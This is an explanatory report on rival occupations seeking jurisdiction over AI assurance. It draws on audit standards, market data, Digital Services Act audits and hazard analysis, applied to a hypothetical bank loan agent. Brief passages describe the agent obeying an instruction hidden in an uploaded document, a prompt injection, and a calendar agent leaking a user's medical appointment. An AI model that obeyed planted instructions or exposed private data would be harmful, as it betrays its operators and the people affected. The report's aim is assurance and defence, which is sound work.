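# Rival occupations competing for jurisdiction over AI assurance

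## What AI assurance is and how occupations lay claim to it

As of 6 December 2026, six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The voluntary accord behind that promise does not specify what kind of professional an auditor must be. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) criticises this gap, though Desai has a stake in the matter as the head of a firm that sells such assessments.

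Several occupations want to do AI assurance. Accountants already examine companies' books and internal procedures, and they see an AI system as one more thing a company should keep under control. Engineers see a machine that can fail, data scientists see a model whose behaviour they can measure, and security testers see a target. Lawyers look for duties that the operator owes and may have broken, and social scientists look at the people the system affects. Most AI systems fit all of these descriptions reasonably well, so the nature of the system does not determine who should check it.

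### Assurance and audit

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how far people can trust an AI system or the organisation running it. This definition follows the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance*, which traces the term to accountancy. People in cyber security and quality management adopted it later. Communication matters because a team that tests a model and keeps the result to itself gives nobody else a reason to trust the model.

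An AI audit is narrower than AI assurance. It examines an AI system, or the processes around it, against stated criteria. In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) emphasises that the auditor compares past or present behaviour with standards, regulations or norms set beforehand. A bank that asks a consultant whether its lending system followed the bank's written lending policy between January and June is asking for an audit, whereas a bank that asks whether the system is any good is asking for advice. Assurance also includes work without predefined criteria, such as impact assessments, which explore how a system will affect people before anyone deploys it, and red teaming, in which testers probe a system as an adversary would.

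In practice, people often treat "audit" and "assurance" as synonyms, as Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) note in *Going pro?*, a study of whether AI assurance could become a profession. Mökander divides audits into technology-oriented ones, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs, and process-oriented ones, which examine the governance and quality management of the company behind it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) keeps "audit" for the technical kind and uses "assurance" for both together, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after the event. Because usage varies, a company can truthfully announce an audit when only its model or only its internal processes have been examined.

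Part of the confusion over the word "audit" is historical. Mökander traces modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament began to require company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety audits, which check whether a business complies with its own policies and the law, grew out of the dangerous factories of the same century. Social scientists use the word differently. Since the 1950s, their "audit studies" have been field experiments in which researchers send out applicants who differ in one characteristic and compare how people treat them. In one such study, which no employer commissioned, researchers answered job advertisements with similar made-up résumés, some under white-sounding names and some under black-sounding ones. Those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a call back. Mökander sees a deep tension between commercial auditors, who work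 to produce comfort (a term from the accounting scholar Michael Power), and activist researchers, who work to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction. An occupation that applies its idea of an audit to AI therefore brings that audit's purpose as well as its technique.

Another set of terms classifies assurance by the reviewer's relationship to the company under review. Groves and colleagues define first-party assurance as a company's assessment of its own products or practices. Second-party assurance comes from an outside provider under contract to the company. A third-party reviewer has no contract with the company; a government might appoint it instead. Under these definitions, the auditors whom the six AI companies hire will be second-party, even if they act independently. Many writers call any outside firm a third party, including one the client pays, and Groves and colleagues concede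 that the boundary is often unclear in practice. The terms do not depend on the reviewer's training, so an accountant, an engineer or a lawyer can work in any of the three positions.

### How an occupation claims work

The sociologist Andrew Abbott supplied the usual vocabulary for such contests in *The System of Professions* (1988). He treated professions as rivals for the same tasks, whereas earlier sociologists had tended to study each profession's development separately. In his account, professions compete for jurisdiction, which is an occupation's recognised claim to do a certain kind of work and to decide how its members should do it.

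An occupation's claim rests on three acts: diagnosis, treatment and inference. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) still takes these acts as its starting point for studying professional expertise. The professional diagnoses a client's problem using the occupation's own categories, then treats it by prescribing one of the occupation's own remedies. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two, and it matters most when the connection is not obvious. If every diagnosis led mechanically to one remedy, the client could use a checklist instead of a professional.

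Abstract concepts let an occupation expand, because a concept that is general enough applies to problems nobody had in mind when it was coined. To an accountant, for example, a "control" is any procedure meant to prevent or detect a failure, so an accountant who knows how to look for controls in a payroll office can also look for them around an AI system. Engineers can do the same with "hazard", and security testers with "vulnerability".

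Occupations press their claims in law, in public opinion and in the workplace. They seek legal rules that reserve the work, the title or the payment for their own members, and they try to persuade the public that they are the natural people to call. In the workplace, the claim depends on who actually does the job, and the boundaries between occupations blur because colleagues pick up one another's skills and managers give work to whoever is available. An occupation can win in one of these places and lose in another, sometimes for a long time.

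Where a contest comes to rest, Abbott speaks of a settlement, meaning a stable division of the contested work. There are six kinds:

- Full jurisdiction: one occupation controls the work and keeps the others out.
- Subordination: one occupation directs, and another does part of the work under its orders, as nurses have long done under doctors.
- Division of labour: two occupations split the work, as equals, into parts that depend on each other.
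- Intellectual jurisdiction: one occupation keeps control of the underlying knowledge while others practise alongside it.
- Advisory jurisdiction: one occupation has a recognised right to interpret or comment on work that another controls.
- Division by client: different occupations do much the same work for different customers.

AI assurance has not reached any of these. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI as a whole system instead of component by component, found that more than half of the documents specify no auditor role. It counted more than 28 approaches to auditing, aimed at 33 qualities, and over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. The review attributes the missing auditor roles to a lack of enforceable standards, which is plausible. But it shows only what the literature leaves unspecified, and companies may be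 more consistent about whom they hire.

People who work in AI assurance agree more about which skills an assurer needs than about how much of each. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who broadly agreed that an assurer needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about the balance between them and how to apply them. The sample is small, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which drew on discussions with industry, regulators and assurance providers, reached nearly the same conclusion. It found that assurers probably need some mixture of machine learning, law and governance, but that the right mixture is unclear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise calls for expertise from a broad range of disciplines. This agreement does not settle the question of jurisdiction, because somebody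 still has to lead the team and sign its report, and somebody has to decide whose doubts are serious enough to delay a launch.

### Who sells assurance now

The most detailed count of suppliers comes from the United Kingdom. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that 524 firms were selling AI assurance goods and services in the country, with 12,572 employees. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) puts their gross value added, roughly the value of what they produce less the cost of what they buy in, at £1.01 billion. The total breaks down as follows:

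| Type of firm | Number | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

The number of specialists is growing, as a government study in 2023 had identified only 17. The count omits universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations because they do not sell commercial services, so it understates how much testing is done.

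The largest group of suppliers, then, is companies that build AI themselves. DSIT suggests this may be because outside firms cannot make suitable assurance tools without seeing how a model was developed, which its developers have already seen. DSIT also doubts that developers alone have the necessary range of expertise, such as in ethics, law and sociology. In its focus groups, with 35 members of the public, participants said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive. In Abbott's terms, developers have a stronger claim to jurisdiction in the workplace than with the public.

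Staff are less evenly spread than firms. Specialised companies and AI developers employ 96% of the workforce, which leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, or two to three each. If the large accountancy and consulting firms are among the diversified firms, which seems likely, their AI assurance practices were still tiny in 2024. Citing DSIT's count, ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, nevertheless called the market a considerable opportunity for accountants. The article also quoted Tim Gordon, of the consultancy Best Practice AI, who guessed that more assurers were trying to work out what they should be doing than were doing it.

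Buyers' habits also favour some occupations over others. DSIT's research found that 98% of those it asked in UK industry were familiar with risk assessments, 94% with compliance audits and 94% with performance testing, but 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming. Business leaders in financial services preferred the terms risk management and governance, while those working on connected and autonomous vehicles knew assurance from vehicle safety testing. A bank seeking assurance will therefore probably start with people who talk about risk and controls, and a maker of self-driving cars with engineers, before either has compared what the different occupations would find.

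More recent figures are patchy. The government's September 2025 roadmap repeated the total of 524 firms and added that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. DSIT had forecast a market of £6.53 billion by 2035 if growth continued at the pace of the previous five years. The roadmap raised that to £18.8 billion, on condition that barriers to AI adoption come down. The assumptions differ so much that neither number is much use as a prediction. For security, which is one part of the field, the UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* reports 66 AI security providers in a 2025 study and 111 in the 2026 study, although some of the increase may come from more thorough searching.

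### The loan agent

The occupations are easier to compare when they all look at the same system. Suppose a bank runs an AI agent, a program built on an AI model that takes actions as well as producing text. Customers apply for loans online and upload documents such as payslips. The agent reads each application, decides on small loans, and pays out the ones it approves by sending an instruction to the bank's payment system. For loans above a set amount, the bank's rules require an employee to sign off before any money leaves. Applicants the agent turns down receive a letter and can appeal to a member of staff.

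Over the course of a year, six things go wrong:

1. For part of the year the human sign-off lapses, and loans that needed it go out without it.
2. The payment system times out while handling a loan. The agent, having received no confirmation, sends the instruction again, and the customer gets the money twice.
3. The agent approves applicants from one group less often than applicants from another.
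4. An applicant uploads a document containing an instruction that a human reader would not notice, and the agent obeys it.
5. The refusal letters leave out reasons that the law obliges the bank to give.
6. Some applicants whom the agent wrongly refused never appeal, so the bank's records of complaints look reassuring.

An accountant would probably attribute the double payment to a missing control, since nobody was matching payments against approved loans, and would recommend a daily reconciliation and then test whether staff carried it out. An engineer would attribute it to the way two components interact when each behaves as designed, and would change the design so that a repeated instruction cannot move money a second time. A security tester would ask whether a customer could cause the timeout deliberately. A lawyer would ask on what terms the bank can recover the money. None of them is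 wrong, but a bank that hires only one will get a report that describes the problem in that occupation's terms and recommends that occupation's remedy.

Each of the next six sections covers one of the faults, in the order listed, and the occupation whose methods suit it best. These pairings are invented, like the rest of the example. The example can illustrate how the methods differ, but it is not evidence that any occupation does better work than another. The first section pairs the lapsed sign-off with accountants.

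## Accountants and the audit of controls

Accountants know the lapsed sign-off best of the loan agent's six faults, because the same failure occurs in purchasing, expenses and payroll. They look for it through an attestation engagement, in which they examine a subject against criteria and issue a formal written conclusion. For engagements other than financial statement audits, accountants in many countries follow the international standard ISAE 3000. American accountants use similar standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for CPAs.

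### From management's claim to the accountant's opinion

An engagement usually starts with a claim by the client's management. A bank's managers, for example, might state in writing that an employee approved every loan above the limit before the money left, from January to December. The accountant then gathers evidence and concludes whether the statement is fair. Management can also skip the statement and have the accountant measure the subject directly. The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart, CPA Canada, described both routes for AI systems in a 2025 joint paper, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. In their scheme, the organisation responsible for the system picks the period the engagement covers, perhaps six months or a year.

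The claim has to be tested against criteria. Accounting standards supply these for a company's accounts, but AI has few equivalents, which the AICPA and CPA Canada name as one of the main obstacles. The two bodies want criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable, complete and understandable, and they let the client, or whoever is responsible for the system, choose them. The bank's sign-off rule meets these requirements easily, since a loan either had an approval before payment or did not. Testing the claim "the agent treats applicants fairly" would first require somebody to define fairness and decide how to measure it. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware calls the talks at this stage "scope negotiation". The vendor works out which risks it is trying to guard against, and that helps determine the criteria. The criteria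 can therefore omit a risk that the vendor would rather not discuss.

Next, the accountant asks where the claim is most likely to be wrong by an amount that would matter to a reader (a "material" amount), and does most of the testing there. At the bank, a software update might have switched off the approval step, or managers might have waived it in a busy month. The agent might also have split one large loan into two small ones, which would not appear on a list of large loans.

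For the testing itself, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list five techniques that ISAE 3000 takes from financial auditing. At the bank they might look like this:

- Inspection: the accountant reads the approval log and the agent's settings.
- Observation: the accountant watches an employee deal with a large loan.
- Inquiry: the accountant asks managers how the sign-off works and whether it ever stopped.
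- Confirmation: the accountant gets a list of payments directly from an outside payment company.
- Re-performance: the accountant submits a large test application and sees whether the agent waits for approval.

Inquiry is the weakest of these here, because managers who never noticed the lapse will honestly deny it.

Accountants also separate tests of controls, which check a procedure, from tests of detail, which check individual results. In ICAEW's example of a credit model that might discriminate by gender, a test of detail involves resubmitting an application with only the gender reversed to see whether the decision changes. A test of controls involves reviewing the documents describing how developers removed gender, and stand-ins for it such as first names, from the training data. ICAEW warns that tests of detail alone may not show whether a machine learning system works, and advises accountants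 to concentrate on controls, as they would wherever volume or complexity makes specific testing impractical.

That advice suits an audit of large numbers of invoices better than an audit of a model. A bank can often rerun thousands of altered applications through its agent cheaply, whereas the documents show only what the developers meant to remove. The model may have inferred an applicant's gender from a field that nobody thought to remove.

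When accountants lack the knowledge to judge something, they bring in experts, and ICAEW expects engagements on AI to rely heavily on these experts. The accountant remains responsible for the conclusion, so must assess the expert's skills, plan the expert's work and decide how far to rely on the result. In Abbott's terms this is subordination, with data scientists working under an accountant's direction. This arrangement depends on the accountant knowing enough about the expert's field to notice poor work. In *A new frontier*, Richard Jackson of EY, one of the four largest accountancy firms, describes a more equal arrangement, a "two-in-the-box mentality" in which an auditor and an IT professional assess the risks together.

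At the end, the accountant gives an opinion at one of two levels. Under reasonable assurance, the higher level, the accountant does enough work to state a positive conclusion, for example that the approval control operated effectively all year in all material respects. Under limited assurance, the accountant does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise. Neither level corresponds to a fixed probability. An accountant who finds serious failures gives a qualified or adverse opinion, and one who cannot get enough evidence issues a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion.

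### What a clean sample is worth

Suppose the bank paid 5,000 loans above the limit during the year. The accountant picks 60 at random and finds an approval for every one. If the true share of loans without approval is p, the chance of drawing 60 clean loans is (1 − p)^60. The accountant looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

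With 95% confidence, then, the lapse rate is below about 4.9%. That still leaves room for roughly 240 unapproved loans.

The sample is more likely to catch a longer lapse. If the lapse lasted one week and the bank lends evenly through the year, one large loan in 52 went out unapproved, and a random sample of 60 will miss all of them 31% of the time. The chance of missing them all falls to about 10% for a two-week lapse and under 1% for a four-week lapse. To lower the limit from 4.9% to 1%, the accountant needs 299 clean loans. One unapproved loan among the original 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7%.

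All of this assumes a random sample from the right list. If bank staff choose the 60 loans, or if all 60 date from December, the 4.9% is meaningless. The list has to come from the payment system, because an accountant who draws loans from the log of approvals will find an approval for every one.

The accountant may not need a sample for this control. If the bank keeps complete databases of payments and approvals, software can check the whole year's payments against the approvals and find every gap, even a lapse of one afternoon.

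Neither the sample nor the full match shows whether the sign-off prevents bad loans. An employee who approves 200 loans an hour without reading them leaves a perfect record. To learn more, the accountant would have to test the reviewers, either by checking how often they overrule the agent or by submitting applications that should fail and counting how many are approved. Neither test is needed to verify management's claim that an employee approved every large loan.

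Accountants turn the other faults into questions about controls in much the same way. For unequal approval rates, they ask whether the bank compares the rates between groups every month and whether anyone acts on the result. For hidden instructions, they ask whether the bank screens uploaded documents, and for missing reasons in refusal letters, they ask who checks the template. These questions have definite answers, which is a large part of their appeal. But a control can operate all year and still miss the fault, for instance if the monthly comparison uses the wrong groups.

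### The profession's claim to the work

The AICPA and CPA Canada argue that CPAs are "uniquely positioned" to build trust in AI. They say CPAs have long-established standards, while others who sell "AI assurance", such as technology consultancies, may not follow the same ones. In *A new frontier*, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA argues that the subject matters less than the rigour of the process, so accountants can apply the process to many subjects. This is a clear case of the expansion by abstraction that Abbott described. Supkis Cheek is more careful about labels, and calls her company's product an "evaluation report" because some places regulate the word "assurance".

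The profession has done some organising to support its claim to AI assurance. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) cites PwC as a firm already doing such work. In December 2026, the AICPA and its partner body for management accountants put Amy Pawlicki in charge of AI alignment and coordination, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki* (2026).

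The "Big Four" accountancy firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have moved into AI assurance, as they did earlier with sustainability reports. PwC launched its "Assurance for AI" in the United States in June 2025 and in Britain a month later (PwC, 2025). KPMG followed in September with services that include monitoring how AI agents behave (Bramwell, 2025). Deloitte and EY were developing their own services in 2025.

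PwC UK (2025) offers formal independent assurance over a client's "relevant AI controls". It also tests how accurate, fair and robust an AI system is, but sells this as an advisory service, which it describes as distinct from assurance. If a bank bought both, only the assurance work would end in an opinion under professional assurance standards. The bank's customers might therefore see a formal conclusion about its procedures, while the results on its AI agent's accuracy stayed in an advisory report.

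Pragasen Morgan, EY's head of technology risk in the UK, explained such caution in Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier*. Morgan said that firms were "still quite a way away" from unequivocally giving assurance of an AI model, because models change as they learn from new data. Morgan also pointed to the liability a firm would face if a product it had assured went wrong, a concern that applies to any model. The argument about changing models is weaker when a developer freezes a model between releases, though the data and tools around it still change.

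### SOC 2 and a standard for agents

In October 2026 the AICPA moved closer to technical testing by joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in an offering that the two call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The offering combines SOC 2, the accountants' best-known report on technology companies, with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

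A SOC 2 report is an attestation by CPAs about an organisation's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to the accountancy firm Cherry Bekaert, a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they operated over a period. The difference would matter to the bank, because the sign-off could pass a Type 1 examination in December even if nobody had used it in April. Companies can also add requirements from other frameworks to a SOC 2 report, such as those for health data or government contracts, so accountants already have a format for attaching a standard like AIUC-1.

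Unlike SOC 2, AIUC-1 covers risks specific to agents, such as unauthorised actions and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that these risks fall outside existing certifications. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* that testers run thousands of adversarial scenarios against the agent and repeat the testing at least quarterly. This comes much closer to examining the agent itself than a review of documents does. Testing quarterly rather than annually also partly addresses Morgan's worry about change.

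Other occupations helped accountants write this part. Schellman, the CPA firm that Desai heads, was the first that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard. It lists a law firm, a cloud-security association and the research organisation MITRE among those who helped to develop the standard. So the AICPA has gained technical testing by attaching its report to a standard that lawyers and security specialists worked on. This doesn't determine who does the testing inside a CPA firm, which can employ as many security testers as it likes.

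Some of the parties have more than one interest in the scheme. AIUC sells both certification and insurance for agents. That could make it strict, because an insurer pays when a certified agent fails, or lenient, because certificates bring in customers. KPMG put its own agent through more than 900 tests to get a certificate and joined the consortium behind the standard in August 2026. It is too early to tell how much a certificate is worth, because there is no public record yet of how certified agents fare compared with others.

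The AICPA has proposed new criteria for SOC 2 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG expects the revision to cover newer technology, including AI.

The combined report might have a gap in the case of the loan agent. SOC 2 reports mostly concern service organisations, such as cloud companies and payroll processors, whose customers want to know that their data is safe. If the bank bought its agent from a vendor, the vendor would obtain the report, and adversarial testing might well have caught the hidden instruction in the uploaded document. But the human sign-off is the bank's own procedure, and an examination of the vendor would not normally test whether the bank's employees were carrying it out.

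### The yearly audits of large platforms

The largest trial of the accountants' method on AI so far has been in the European Union. The Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The Act covers recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees, and requires platforms to assess the wider risks their services create. Much of what the auditor checks, such as contact details and terms of service, has little to do with AI. According to Deloitte, the audits must reach reasonable assurance.

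The Act requires auditors to be independent, technically competent and expert in risk management, but they need not be accountants. The platforms choose their own auditors, and most chose Big Four firms. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The audit reports closely follow the attestation pattern. The one published by X (2025) starts with the auditor's report, followed by a statement from X's management and a list of the tests and their results.

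Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round. For the results of both rounds, the fullest source is KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), though KPMG is one of the auditors:

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
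| Obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

*From regulation to reality* (van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank, 2024) counts 18 negative reports in the first round, while KPMG's percentage implies 16. The difference probably comes from two services on which the auditor gave no overall opinion.

The overall opinions look much worse than the findings on individual obligations because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Google (2025) objected to this rule after EY found that its services met 94% of their audited obligations but still had to issue a negative opinion on each service. The objection has some force, since a reader cannot tell from the overall opinion whether a platform failed at paperwork or failed to protect children. But the percentages for individual obligations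 exclude those on which auditors reached no conclusion, so a platform's score can improve when its auditor declines to judge a weak area.

The worst result in the second round was on the requirement that platforms promptly tell people what they decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision, where 43% of reports were negative. An accountant can check this by sampling notices and reading the dates. The second round produced no negative opinions on recommender systems. Platforms may have complied with those rules, but the way auditors tested compliance gives reason to doubt it.

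Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, all by EY, with KPMG's report on TikTok. One rule requires platforms to let users change how recommendations work. EY said it had compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the options, but for Facebook and Instagram it reported that the option existed and was easy to find. KPMG wrote that it could not get enough evidence about how TikTok's options had worked over the whole period. The auditors who admitted such limits gave negative conclusions, while those who published little support for their claims gave positive ones. Another rule bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. Meta's auditors accepted users' stated age as reasonable certainty, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult.

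Solarova and colleagues worked only from public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may contain better tests. Even so, they cite a finding that shows the danger of relying on what a platform says about itself. For 34% of the videos it showed to certain research accounts, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

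Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, attributes part of the problem to the audit criteria. For Facebook, EY copied the legal text and added management's definitions of vague terms, such as 72 hours for "timely" handling of complaints. EY and Meta had agreed that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook and Instagram offered users a feed without profiling, as the law requires, but campaigners complained that the setting did not persist. EY did not raise this issue, and it had never worked out what the law required beyond the option's existence. As with the sign-off problem, a control existed but nobody had asked whether it achieved anything.

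In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give an opinion or "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. EY did inspect some of YouTube's code and documentation to check that the main parameters matched what YouTube had published.

The auditors also left out obligations that the European Commission was investigating. EY skipped 14 for Facebook, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence EY had not seen. An industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had recommended this approach. Holznagel finds no basis for it in the Act, and it leaves obligations unaudited where regulators already suspect a problem. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally settled whether auditors may skip these obligations.

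FTI Consulting, which is not one of the Big Four, audited X in the first round and did not follow the recommendation. It gave negative conclusions on how X had assessed and reduced the risks from its service. X rejected FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the next round, and BDO withheld its conclusions on the obligations under investigation. By KPMG's count, X then had no negative conclusion on any single obligation. BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

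*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warned that research methods for testing algorithms might not survive the "standardising grip" of traditional auditors. The first rounds of audits fit that warning to a fair extent, but the accountants' training only partly explains this. The EU's audit rules require tests of algorithms only where the auditor has reasonable doubts, and there was not yet an agreed standard for a good risk assessment. FTI, which audited X, was tougher under the same rules, which suggests that auditors had a choice, although X may also have complied less than other platforms. Even FTI's criticisms mostly concerned procedure. Some accountants did go beyond controls. KPMG notes that Booking.com's auditor relied mainly on direct tests of results, and that Zalando's never found the platform's controls sufficient to support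 an opinion.

### The accountants' answer

Accountants can reply that a method is only as good as the obligations on the person who signs, and that their own obligations are unusually heavy. Their independence rules restrict an accountant's financial and personal ties to a client. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's ethics committee revised these rules for attestation work, effective 15 June 2026. But the rules govern the auditor and leave the client free to hire somebody else next year, so X broke no rule by replacing FTI.

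Accountants also check one another through peer review of CPA firms, and the AICPA has told reviewers how to look for weaknesses in SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The need for that guidance is fairly clear, since CPAs themselves warn in the Journal of Accountancy (2026) that promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports threaten quality and objectivity. In financial auditing, where outside inspection is well established, the Journal of Accountancy reports that the US audit regulator found far fewer cases of insufficient evidence among the 2025 audits it inspected than a year earlier. That result is encouraging about inspection, but it isn't evidence about audits of AI.

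Liability is probably the strongest part of the answer. Claims against auditors are infrequent but exceptionally expensive, so a firm has good reason not to sign a conclusion it cannot support. Fear of these claims also gives it a reason to sign off on less. Albert believes this fear explains the refusal to judge obligations under investigation, and Morgan cited it when explaining why EY would not yet vouch for a model. A regulator that wants accountants to give opinions on algorithms may have to specify what evidence would be enough, so that a firm can tell when it has met the standard.

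Accountants do not claim to have all the expertise an audit needs themselves. According to *A new frontier*, licensing rules require a CPA to have the necessary expertise on the team, which for AI includes an understanding of code, data security and testing. This duty applies only to the subject that the client and accountant have agreed on. A data scientist who helps audit the bank's sign-off might notice that the agent approves one group of applicants less often than another. The accountant could mention this to the bank's managers, but the published opinion would still cover only whether an employee approved the large loans.

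## Engineers and the analysis of hazards

Checking that large loans have a sign-off does not catch the loan agent's second fault, the repeated instruction that led to a customer being paid twice. The bank had properly approved the loan, and the agent and the payment system both worked as designed.

Safety engineers have dealt with accidents like this for decades. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when drivers could not get rental cars off the ferries in Washington state. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, and the ferries' motion triggered it, so a more reliable device would not have helped. Engineers therefore treat safety as a property of a whole system in use, which for the bank includes the agent, the payment system, the staff and the customers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors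 Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to hazards.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, blames part of the confusion about AI safety on the word "alignment", which AI researchers use for making a system's goals match human values. Khlaaf argues that engineers would call this a requirement, a statement of what the system should do, whereas safety concerns the harm a system might do to others even while it meets its requirements. The agent's repeated instruction, for example, served the bank's aim of getting approved customers their money promptly, but that did not make the instruction safe.

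The system being analysed can extend far beyond the software. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe argues that designers who had considered how a false accusation affects a family would have seen the need for proper ways to contest one. That need is easier to see in hindsight, but testing only the algorithm's accuracy would not have revealed it.

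### The double payment, step by step

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, is a hazard analysis designed for accidents in which no part fails. It begins with losses, which can be anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable. The bank loses the second payment if the customer spends it and cannot repay it. The customer also loses, by ending up with a debt they did not ask for.

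The analyst next identifies the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. Here, the hazard is that the bank has paid out more money for a loan than it approved. This is a hazard even though some customers would notice and return the extra money, because the definition covers the worst case. "The payment system times out" would be a poor choice of hazard, because it names one possible cause, and an analyst who starts there may overlook other ways the bank could pay twice.

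Stating the opposite of the hazard gives a safety constraint: the total paid out on a loan must never exceed the approved amount. If this constraint is violated, a second one requires the bank to detect the overpayment and limit the loss.

The analyst then draws the system as a set of controllers and the things they control. The agent controls the payment system by sending instructions, and gets confirmations back. Bank staff control the agent by setting its limits and signing off large loans. For each instruction, the analyst works through four ways in which it could be unsafe:

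| What the agent does | Result for the instruction "pay this loan" |
|---|---|
| Does not send it | An approved customer never gets the money |
| Sends it when it should not | The bank pays a loan that it has already paid |
| Sends it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The money leaves before an employee has signed off |
| Stops it too soon or continues it too long | Does not apply, since a payment is a single act |

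The second row is the double payment. The third is the lapsed sign-off, so an engineer would find the same fault as the accountants, but by a different method.

The last step is to find out why the agent would pay a loan twice. Thomas (2024) explains that a controller acts on beliefs it forms from feedback, and these can be wrong. The agent treated the loan as unpaid because it had received no confirmation. But a missing confirmation can mean either that the instruction never arrived or that the payment went through and the confirmation got lost. A similar error caused the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software mistook these for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

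The analyst also looks for other causes. Two copies of the agent might pick up the same application, or an employee might see a loan listed as unpaid and pay it by hand while the agent is retrying.

One remedy is for the agent to check whether the first payment went through before it sends another instruction. This fails if the first instruction is still queued, because the check will find no payment. A better remedy is to give each approved loan one reference number and have the payment system refuse a second payment with the same number. The agent has to reuse that number on every attempt. If it generates a new one each time, the customer still gets the money twice.

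Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, argue that software outside the agent should enforce rules like this, because nobody can guarantee that a language model will follow them. They would intercept every action before it takes effect and apply four kinds of rule. For the loan agent, these might be:

- Block a second payment on the same loan.
- Require a status check after every timeout.
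- Allow the first payment on an approved small loan.
- Ask an employee to confirm any payment above the limit.

Doshi and colleagues analysed an example of a calendar agent that moves meetings and emails the people affected. In the example, the agent tells colleagues about the user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. They wrote a formal description of the agent's tools and rules, and used software to search every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks of private data when the rules were left out, and none when they were included. This result applies only to the formal description, because they had not yet built the program that would intercept a real agent's actions. It also depends on somebody labelling private data correctly. A bank's rule against double payments is easier to enforce, because it only requires checking whether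 two reference numbers match.

### What a safety case adds

A hazard analysis produces a list of constraints for designers to meet. Whoever decides whether to launch the agent also needs a reason to believe that the design meets them. In many industries, that reason comes from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), formal safety cases began in Britain and have spread to fields such as healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers start one early in development and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service.

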